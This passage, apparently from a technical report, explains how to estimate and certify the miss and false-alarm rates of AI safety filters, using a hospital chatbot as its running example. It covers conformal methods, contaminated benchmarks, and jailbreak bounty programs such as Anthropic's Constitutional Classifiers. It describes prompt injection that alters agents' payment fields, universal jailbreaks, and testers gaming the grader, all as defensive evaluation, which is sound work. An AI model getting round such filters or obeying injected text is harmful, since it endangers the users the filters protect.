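Allowing more edits would not solve this problem. Translating a 12-token request into Spanish may replace all 12 tokens, but a filter guaranteed to block the request after up to 12 replacements would also have to block every harmless 12-token message. To cover the translation without covering the harmless messages, a guarantee would need a workable definition of similarity in meaning, which none of these methods has.

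Researchers can instead sample rewordings. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed limits on a language model's behavior for one prompt at a time. To cover paraphrases and different system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model), it draws prompts at random from a chosen distribution and counts how many it classifies as risky. This gives a statistical estimate of how common risky prompts are in that distribution, but an attacker can still choose a wording that the distribution rarely or never produces.

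## Estimating the miss rate from test samples

The hospital's claim is that the filter misses at most 2% of harmful messages, and none of the proofs so far can establish this. The alternative is to run the filter on harmful messages, count how many get through, and use the count to estimate the miss rate on untested messages. The calculation is short, but it relies on assumptions about where the test messages came from.

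### A test with no misses

Suppose a filter's true miss rate is p, and testers draw n harmful messages at random from the traffic. The filter catches each message with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, it catches all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

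> p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot rule out 1,000 misses in a million harmful attempts.

| Maximum miss rate claimed | Harmful items needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

If a person needs 30 seconds to confirm that an item is harmful, confirming 3 million takes 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. A filter that misses exactly one item in a million would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. A filter would need a true miss rate of about one in 28 million to have a 90% chance of passing.

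If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers must read about 149,000 randomly drawn exchanges to find the 149 harmful ones the hospital needs. Reading only the exchanges the filter flagged would be quicker, but it would leave out every miss.

The items must also be new to the filter. If developers retrain the filter on its misses and repeat the test with the same items, finding zero misses no longer supports the 3/n limit.

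In the study by Kezins and colleagues, the Llama filter missed none of 100 harmful items. By this calculation, the upper limit on its miss rate for similar items is about 3%, which would be too high for the hospital.

### When some items get through

The same reasoning works when there are misses. If the filter misses k of n items, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would happen only 5% of the time:

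> Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, for i from 0 to k

This is the exact binomial limit. A computer finds p by trial and error. For 3,000 independent items, the results are:

| Misses | Observed miss rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

If the hospital tests 1,000 harmful exchanges, 12 or fewer misses would support its 2% ceiling. Showing that the true rate is above 2%, at the same level of confidence, would take about 29 misses. A result between those two numbers is inconclusive, so a vendor whose filter misses 18 of 1,000 cannot yet claim a rate of at most 2%, even though the observed rate is 1.8%.

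A two-sided interval gives a lower limit too, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Anthropic's test of auto mode had about nine misses in 52 dangerous actions, for an interval of 8% to 30%. The later test with planted commands had 116 misses in 1,053 trials, for an interval of about 9% to 13%.

Many evaluations use a shortcut based on the bell curve, in which the margin of error is 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). When a test has no misses, the observed p is 0 and so is the margin, which would make 20 clean trials as conclusive as 20 million. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the shortcut for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the shortcut for large samples.)

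### Many items from a few templates

Developers often use templates to enlarge test sets. For example, a developer might write 60 harmful requests and have a program produce 50 variants of each by changing names, places or phrasing. This gives 3,000 items, but a filter that catches one variant of a request will probably catch the others, so each extra variant adds less evidence than a new request would.

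The within-template correlation, ρ, measures how closely the outcomes for two variants of the same template agree. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If each outcome has variance v, the variance of the total for m variants is m · v for the items themselves plus m(m − 1) · ρ · v for the pairs. That is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the effective sample size:

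> n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 variants and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 3,000 items then count as about 278, and the upper limit after a clean test rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

| Templates | Variants of each | Correlation | Effective sample size | Limit after no misses (3/n_eff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 50 | 0.2 | 278 | 1.1% |
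| 60 | 50 | 1 | 60 | 5% |
| 600 | 5 | 0.2 | 1,667 | 0.2% |

The correction is approximate. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a test with no misses, because they cannot see whether misses cluster. They can estimate it from an older version of the filter that missed some samples, or report the limit for several values of ρ. Writing more templates helps more than generating more variants.

Correlations in real test sets can be much higher than 0.2. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on twelve families of published attacks. In one family, SAA, all 500 prompts contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the string of characters added to it. A detector called MTK, which examines the internal calculations of the model it protects, caught 11.4% of these prompts on Llama 2 at a false alarm rate of 5.4%. At a slightly lower threshold,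 with a false alarm rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them.

The team then applied the same attack to 850 different requests, and MTK caught 11.2% of them. It caught 93.5% of the same requests without the added string. The attack format mattered much more than the request, so the test mostly measured how well MTK catches a single format, even with 850 requests.

### Choosing a threshold to meet a limit

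The methods described so far estimate the miss rate at a fixed threshold. In conformal risk control, the operator instead chooses a limit α on the error rate and uses labeled examples, called the calibration data, to find a threshold that meets it. For misses, the procedure has three steps.

1. Collect n harmful messages and record the filter's score for each.
2. For each possible threshold, count the misses, m.
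3. Choose the highest threshold at which (m + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

The highest such threshold causes the fewest false alarms. With 1,000 messages and an α of 2%, the formula allows 19 misses, so the threshold goes just below the 20th-lowest score. A new harmful message gets through only if it scores below the threshold, which would put it among the lowest 20 of the 1,001 messages. If the new message is equally likely to have any rank, the chance of this is 20/1,001, or just under 2%.

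This argument assumes nothing about the shape of the scores or the quality of the filter. A poor filter gets a very low threshold and blocks many harmless messages. But the argument requires the new message and the calibration messages to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If patients start using new slang, or the hospital opens a service for teenagers, new messages may tend to score lower than the old ones, and the 2% limit is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee also fails if an attacker chooses the message.

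As Angelopoulos (2026) explains in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, the original method controls only the expected error, which is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new messages. In the example, nearly half of all calibration sets would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 2%. To be 95% confident that its own threshold's true miss rate is at most 2%, the hospital could allow only 12 misses in the 1,000 messages, the same number as in the exact binomial calculation. A related framework, Learn-then-Test, provides this stronger guarantee. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), it computes an upper confidence bound on the error at each candidate threshold and corrects for having tried several.

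Small samples limit both approaches. Even with no misses, the conformal formula gives 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a million requires 999,999 calibration items.

### Conformal methods in safety filters

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal risk control to agents' tool calls to stop text in an email or on a web page from changing a field against the user's wishes, for example by replacing the account that receives a payment. Fields that name a recipient or account made up about 12% of all fields in the data, so a 1% limit on errors averaged over all fields could allow an error rate of about 8% in these fields. In one test with a 10% limit on the average, the actual average was only 2.9%, but the method missed every attacked field of this type.

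Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1% limit, 0.0% to 0.3% of recipient and account fields were wrong across six models. However, the scores used the attacker's own text, which a deployed filter would not have, and the agents' measured usefulness was only 9% to 15%. Passwords and other credentials were too rare for a useful limit. No calibration set contained more than 22 of these fields, so the lowest limit the formula could support averaged 6.7% for one model and 63.6% for another. Rahman and colleagues also note that fields from the same task may be correlated, in which case n overstates the evidence, as it does with templates.

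The method can limit false alarms instead of misses if the calibration data consist of harmless items. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested this on email, using language models to score messages as phishing or legitimate, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. With Claude Sonnet 4, an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data produced 4.0% false alarms. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%.

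The large drop for GPT-4o came from its coarse scores. The model used only ten different values across the whole collection, so even the smallest effective change to the threshold reclassified every message with the same score. Averaging three runs gave finer scores and raised detection to 73.2%. Filters that reason before they answer can have the same problem. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such filter's scores were at or near 0 or 1. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the filter kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harm.

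Operators can also use conformal methods to check whether their calibration data still match incoming data. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared incoming attack prompts with several known types of attack. Their detector averages the evidence against each known type over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best match is poor three times in a row. It recognized 45.8% of unseen types. A version that used the whole history recognized 64.8%, but old attacks could affect its results for longer. With either version added, an existing filter escalated 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would have succeeded. The method assumes a stream of attack prompts, so an operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary messages.

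### Familiar and unfamiliar test sets

A sample from a public benchmark supports a limit on the miss rate for that benchmark, but real traffic may be different. The benchmark may also be contaminated, meaning that the filter's training data included its items or close copies of them. The filter may then recognize those items without being able to recognize similar harm elsewhere. If a filter misses nothing on a contaminated benchmark, the result can't support the 3/n limit for new items, however many items the benchmark contains.

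In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten filters on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Five of the results show how much the ranking changed between the two sets.

| Filter | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
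| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Chance does not explain Qwen3Guard's drop. Its 49 correct answers out of 145 give an interval of about 26% to 42%, far below 91%. But the new prompts also differed in kind. Many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research, and some look innocent, such as a question from a supposed vendor, "What's the process for accessing your vendor database?" A filter may let this through because its developers don't consider it harmful. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination. The prompt counts for each source add up to 1,545, but the stated total is 1,445.

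The small drops in the last two rows may not reflect better judgment either. Both filters wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts in the full test, and 135 of the 145 new prompts were labeled harmful, which favors a filter that flags too much.

A filter can also do well on test items it has never seen if they come from a source used in its training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of language models. The usual kind of test trains on some items from every dataset and tests on others. With Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUC of 0.996, where AUC is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset in turn after training only on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912.

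The likely reason is that datasets have recognizable styles. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier can score well by learning, for example, that prompts in the style of the Enron email archive are safe. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Seven standard techniques for reducing this dependence on style failed to close the gap.

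Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, also ran two of Meta's filters on the collection.

| Items | Flagged by Prompt Guard 2 | Flagged by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Instructions hidden in outside text | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100.0% | 15.2% |
| Harmless items | 0.4% | 3.0% |

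An average over all harmful items would depend mostly on how many of each type the benchmark included. Some of the figures are also low partly because the test doesn't match the filter's purpose, since Llama Guard's training focused on harmful conversation. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports miss rates of 34.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 50.2% for Google's ShieldGemma, and also notes that such filters can miss more harm outside their documented coverage. None of these numbers can replace a test on the hospital's own patients' messages about self-harm, with enough messages to support a limit on the miss rate.

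### False alarms on real traffic

Harmless test items can be unrepresentative too. Developers often use tidy questions and instructions written for training language models. Real users make typos, paste in long documents, write fiction about crime, and ask about frightening symptoms. If the harmless test items all look harmless, the measured false alarm rate will be too low.

Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on Dolly, a collection of written instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. MTK's false alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the protected model. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the thresholds set on Dolly gave false alarm rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

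The thresholds were based on only 200 Dolly prompts, so some error was expected, but the researchers calculate that chance would rarely push the false alarm rate above about 9%. When they set MTK's threshold with equally small samples of ToxicChat, the rate stayed lower than with Dolly.

Raising the threshold to suit real traffic brings false alarms back down but also lets more attacks through. The detection rates below are averages over the twelve attack families.

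| Model protected by MTK | False alarms on ToxicChat with the Dolly threshold | Attacks caught with a 5% target on ToxicChat | Attacks caught with a 1% target on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2. A vendor who reported this figure next to a 5% false alarm rate would be combining results that the filter cannot achieve together on real traffic. With the 1% target, no detector that examines a model's internal calculations caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. AUC hides this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would use. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUC of 0.962 but caught only 17.4% of attacks at the strict setting.

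The hospital's ceiling on false alarms is 0.5%, half the strictest target in that study. The hospital can check this more easily than its miss rate because nearly all of its traffic is harmless. By the same 3/n rule, about 600 randomly chosen harmless exchanges with no false alarms would support the 0.5% limit. But reviewers have to draw the sample from all traffic, including blocked messages, because the conversations the filter let through contain no false alarms.

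Any report should also give the two error rates separately. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is correct 99.9% of the time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows that calibration error, a common measure of how well a filter's scores match the actual frequency of attacks, has the same problem. It is an average over all messages, so harmless messages dominate it as attacks become rarer. Some detectors of hidden instructions looked well calibrated overall but gave real attacks scores close to zero.

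## Testing the filter against determined attackers

The hospital claims that at most 10% of the people who try to beat the filter succeed within 50 attempts. Random samples of traffic can't support this claim, because attackers look for messages the filter gets wrong and try again after a failure.

### How attempts add up

Suppose each attempt gets through with the same probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

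> 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

The hospital allows its filter to miss 2% of harmful messages. If each attempt by an attacker had the same 2% chance of getting through, 64% of attackers would succeed within 50 attempts. To keep that figure to 10%, the chance per attempt would have to be about 0.2%.

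An attacker's chance per attempt also need not equal the miss rate, which is an average over messages from patients, most of whom aren't trying to hide anything. If a filter misses 2% of messages because it misses every message of one unusual kind, an attacker who learns to write that kind will get through every time. Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate the attacker's chances. A classifier with no randomness gives the same message the same score each time, so sending it 50 times amounts to one attempt.

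Attackers also learn from failure. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, and they learn enough from each failure to make the next attempt 1.05 times as likely to succeed. The 50th attempt then has a 2.2% chance, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 34%, compared with 10% for an attacker who learns nothing.

How fast an attacker learns to get past a filter depends on the feedback from each attempt. A lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, so 50 different guesses have a 5% chance of opening it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs at most 30 guesses. A visible harm score could similarly help an attacker by showing whether each change to a prompt brought it closer to passing, which is why the hospital's claim specifies that users cannot see the scores.

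Cunningham and colleagues observe that adversaries typically develop new attacks that get around defenses that used to work. If one attacker posts a working method online, the next may need only one attempt, and the share of attackers who succeed can rise above 10% without any change to the filter.

### Designing a fair fight

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sets out five steps for developers in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025).

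1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the safeguards, including any that keep attackers off the system altogether and any that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather and document evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new attacks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

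The institute wants outsiders either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the institute, describe the attack test in more detail in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. As a general rule, they say testers should have every advantage a real attacker would have, and preferably more, so that if the test is wrong, it overstates the danger.

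The first step is to decide what the testers can do and what they are told. They can send any input, search the internet, use other AI models and spend a cash budget. If the developer plans to publish a description of the filter at launch, the testers should have it too. They are also allowed to start with whichever harmful requests look easiest, although a real attacker would need answers to particular questions.

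The testers also need to be skilled and motivated. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and paying them a wage plus a bonus for success. The developer would drop contractors who did much worse than the rest. A public bounty program, which pays outsiders for the failures they report, would bring in a wider range of people. None of the contractors should own shares in the developer, because a successful attack might delay a product they would profit from.

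Testers should get as much time as real attackers would have, which may be months. Account bans complicate the test, because banned testers would spend their time opening new accounts instead of attacking the filter. Clymer and colleagues would therefore tell testers when they would have been banned and add a time penalty. A separate team would measure how long it takes to get around a ban.

The organizers also have to define success. In this design, a grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Testers learn their score after each submission, which a real attacker would not. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many harmful requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours. A pass or fail result would hide the difference between a filter that takes two hours to beat and one that takes 200.

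The developer shouldn't train the filter on the testers' attempts, except through the repair process the developer will also use after release. Otherwise the filter may learn to stop only these testers. The organizers should also set the length of the test in advance, or the developer could end it before the testers find a failure.

If the testers find no failures, the sample size is the number of testers, not the number of messages. For the hospital, 29 testers who each made 50 unsuccessful attempts would support the 10% limit at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a random sample with no misses. The result would apply only to attackers no more capable or determined than the testers, so a report of "no failures" should state who the testers were, what they knew, how long they worked and what they could have earned.

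### Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from such tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models produced the training examples using a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the "constitution." One classifier checked requests and another checked answers.

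The team ran a two-month bounty program through HackerOne, a company that organizes such programs. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filter blocked them at least three times. Each tester received a description of the system's design and ten forbidden questions. The goal was a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single strategy that got the model to answer all ten.

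An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a model without safety training. A language model graded each answer against a list of details the typical answer would contain. Testers could usually resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. A report could earn up to $15,000, and the program paid $95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six with at least half the detail the unprotected model gave. When the team required the full detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and no tester got answers to more than six across all their reports combined.

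The team reports more than 3,000 hours of testing. It estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but it calibrated that estimate using the testers' own reports of their hours, which may be too high. If people discover universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 3,000 hours is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one per 1,000 hours.

One apparent universal jailbreak didn't count because an implementation error had let through up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier flagged it. Excluding it makes sense for a claim about the classifier, but customers use the whole system, which failed in this case.

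The grading was also a weak point. The most successful testers mostly exploited the scoring, for example by getting long answers that earned points but had little practical use. Only four reports answered the hardest question at half the detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so a different choice of questions could also have produced a very different result.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the goal itself, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show concerning gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a novice needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of making such a weapon. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of yielding a detailed answer, the novice would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But this calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, which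 the results for the ten questions contradict. The argument also doesn't apply to the hospital, where a single harmful answer can be enough.

### The filter that people attacked and the filter that was practical

The version that withstood the bounty program refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for it to be deployed. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The paper's abstract reports these figures alongside the 3,000 hours, but those hours were spent testing the earlier version.

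The improved version covered only chemical weapons, and Anthropic tested it with automatically generated attacks. The company reports that their success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. These figures are estimates from a fixed set of prompts, although some used techniques held back from training. The team also replayed a sample of the bounty program's prompts against an improved filter with the original, broader constitution. This filter stopped more of them than the bounty program's filter had, with a false-alarm rate of about 1.74% on live traffic. However, the researchers acknowledge that the testers had written those prompts to beat a different system.

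In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a demonstration system. The test had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, so a five-day test would have missed them. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

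The success rate depends on who counts as an attacker. Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 participants who passed at least one question. The four people who succeeded were 1.2% of that group and 0.03% of all 13,960 people who tried the system. The smaller percentage doesn't mean the risk of misuse is low, since anyone could use a method once it is published.

The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and found one universal jailbreak. Even if the two systems had been the same, this would be consistent with finding none in 3,000 hours, because both results fit a true rate of one discovery every few thousand hours.

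Anthropic points out that the public test made attacks easier in two ways. Participants got immediate grades, while a real attacker could judge an answer only by trying to follow it. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run.

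### What the 2026 successor adds

Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounty programs on four systems, including the exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

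| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the program | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

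The clearest improvements are fewer false alarms and less computation. The final version refuses about a third less live traffic than the first system and needs only 3.5% as much computing power. Unlike the 2025 paper's headline figures, these describe the same design that people attacked.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. The final version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on a single discovery. The first and final systems had 14 known vulnerabilities between them. If both were equally vulnerable per attempt, the final one would still have at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and payments partway through the series.

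The rate per attempt is also a poor measure of what a determined person can do. The one vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find, less than a working week. At the program's average pace, that is about 3,400 attempts, far more than the 50 in the hospital's claim. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the program's 1,736 hours, but if we again assume a steady rate, that result is compatible with one about every 580 hours.

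Tests of the two-stage version show how much the result depends on the attackers' skill. Nobody in its bounty program found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A customer who read only the bounty results would have overestimated the system's strength.

In these tests, skilled, paid attackers needed tens of hours to get detailed weapons information past the newer filters, if they succeeded at all. The final filter provided this resistance at a cost and refusal rate that a commercial service can accept. The tests do not give a probability that the next attacker will fail, and they did not cover self-harm or other subjects outside the constitution.

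### From test results to a safety case

A developer still has to decide whether "tens of hours" is enough. It can use a safety case to organize that decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such cases long before AI developers did. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse, in which a developer argues either that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm or that safeguards control a model that has it.

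OpenAI's September 2026 statement on safety cases concerns training runs. That is a wider use of the idea than justifying a filter.

In the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025), the purpose is to connect test results to decisions about release. The example by Clymer and colleagues does this for a chat assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. In simplified form, the developer has to defend five claims:

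1. The assistant could raise the risk above a set limit only by helping novices along one known route.
2. The attack test does not overstate how hard it is to get past the safeguards.
3. Given the test results, the expected harm is below the limit and will stay there for at least a month, even if the safeguards suddenly fail.
4. The developer will correct the problem within a month of seeing that the risk is heading toward the limit.
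5. The safeguards will stay in place.

The third claim needs a model of how delay affects attackers. In an invented example, a novice needs answers to 100 requests, makes five a day, and would have a 10% chance of success after 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days of work, the novice reaches the same 10% chance on day 50. If 40% of such novices would keep going for 20 days but only 5% for 50, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes to an eighth. The developer multiplies the expected successes by the damage each would cause, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

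Monitoring and repair support the fourth claim. Testers keep attacking the system after release and watch for attack methods that others publish or sell. The developer adds new attacks to the training data, updates the models every 24 hours, and restricts access if that isn't enough. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough.

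Several parts of this argument rest only on expert judgment, including the choice of harmful requests and the numbers in the risk model. If the experts underestimate how long attackers will persist, even a perfectly accurate attack test will lead to the wrong decision. Clymer and colleagues call the risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Still, because the argument is written out, a reviewer can see which numbers to dispute.

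The hospital could use most of this structure, but it could not allow a month for repairs, because a harmful answer about self-harm can reach a patient in one conversation, while the simulated attackers need weeks of help before they can hurt anyone. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem. The hospital can also hardly ban a patient in crisis for sending alarming messages. Its case would have to depend mainly on how often attacks succeed. Monitoring and rapid repair would help protect later patients.

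## Checking the verification tool and the deployed filter

A solver can report a false property as proved, a grader can overlook misses, and an operator can run a different filter from the one tested. The hospital should therefore ask for evidence about the tools and the installed filter as well as the test results.

### False proofs from software bugs

Bound propagation is a sound method, meaning it never proves a false claim, but the programs that implement it are large and built for speed, and some contain bugs. In the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every problem about a set of vision transformers, and no other tool had found a counterexample to contradict them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

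A false counterexample is easy to expose, since anyone can run the network on it. To expose false proofs, Zhou and colleagues built problems whose answers they knew. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs but classify almost everything nearby correctly, so that the usual attack programs would not find the planted errors. This produced 206 problems with a hidden counterexample, and a tool that declares any of them proved has a bug. They added 260 ordinary problems so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

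The benchmark exposed bugs in three of the four tools tested. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for the same two networks because both relied on a software library that mishandled average pooling, a step that averages the values inside a sliding window. The library assumed the window always moves by its own width. Comparing the two tools' results would not have revealed the bug, because they agreed. The library's developers fixed it after seeing the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 19 of the 20 false properties of vision transformers as proven.

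Zhou and colleagues also planted bugs in two of the verifiers to see how large a bug had to be before the benchmark caught it. One bug narrowed the ranges the tools worked with, and it produced its first false proof only when the ranges were 26% to 50% too narrow, depending on the network and the tool. So a tool can pass this benchmark and still have subtler bugs.

At the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and an early prototype had 955. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one, so guessing "proved" raises its expected score only if it is right more than 94% of the time. But the organizers can penalize a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample; otherwise it earns 10 points. The organizers eventually want tools to supply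 proofs that others can check.

### Proofs that a second program can recheck

A verifier can write out its reasoning in steps that a much simpler program can confirm. For example, in the toy network from earlier, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), z = 1.5 − a − b, and x lies between −1 and 1. The verifier can prove that z is always above 0 by assuming that it is not and deriving a contradiction in each of two cases.

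| Case | Assumption that z ≤ 0 | Known limit on x | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | 1.5 − x ≤ 0 | x ≤ 1 | 1.5 ≤ 1 |
| x ≤ 0 | 1.5 + x ≤ 0 | −x ≤ 1 | 1.5 ≤ 1 |

The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every x, that each formula for z is right, and that the sums are correct. It can do this without information about how the verifier found the proof. Marabou's proofs for larger networks have the same structure, a tree of cases with a contradiction at the end of each branch. The Farkas lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like 1.5 ≤ 1.

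According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), the method works only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees of its own. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou itself. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that avoids rounding errors and has a formally verified core. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format for SMT solvers, so an independent program can check them. The verifier produced valid proofs in "the vast majority of cases", and an operator should treat the remaining results as unproved.

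Few verifiers produce such proofs, and the proofs can be enormous because their size depends on how often the verifier split the problem into cases (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). Size is much less of a problem for written rules. The proof of the shop's refund limit had only two cases, which a person could check by hand.

Rechecking catches bugs in the verifier, but the checker may share the verifier's assumptions. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) mentions one such assumption, that the network uses exact arithmetic.

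### Rounding in the deployed network

Computers round most numbers to a fixed number of digits. The single-precision format cannot represent 16,777,217, so a computer that uses it calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 as 0. In double precision the answer is 1. The order matters too, because 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

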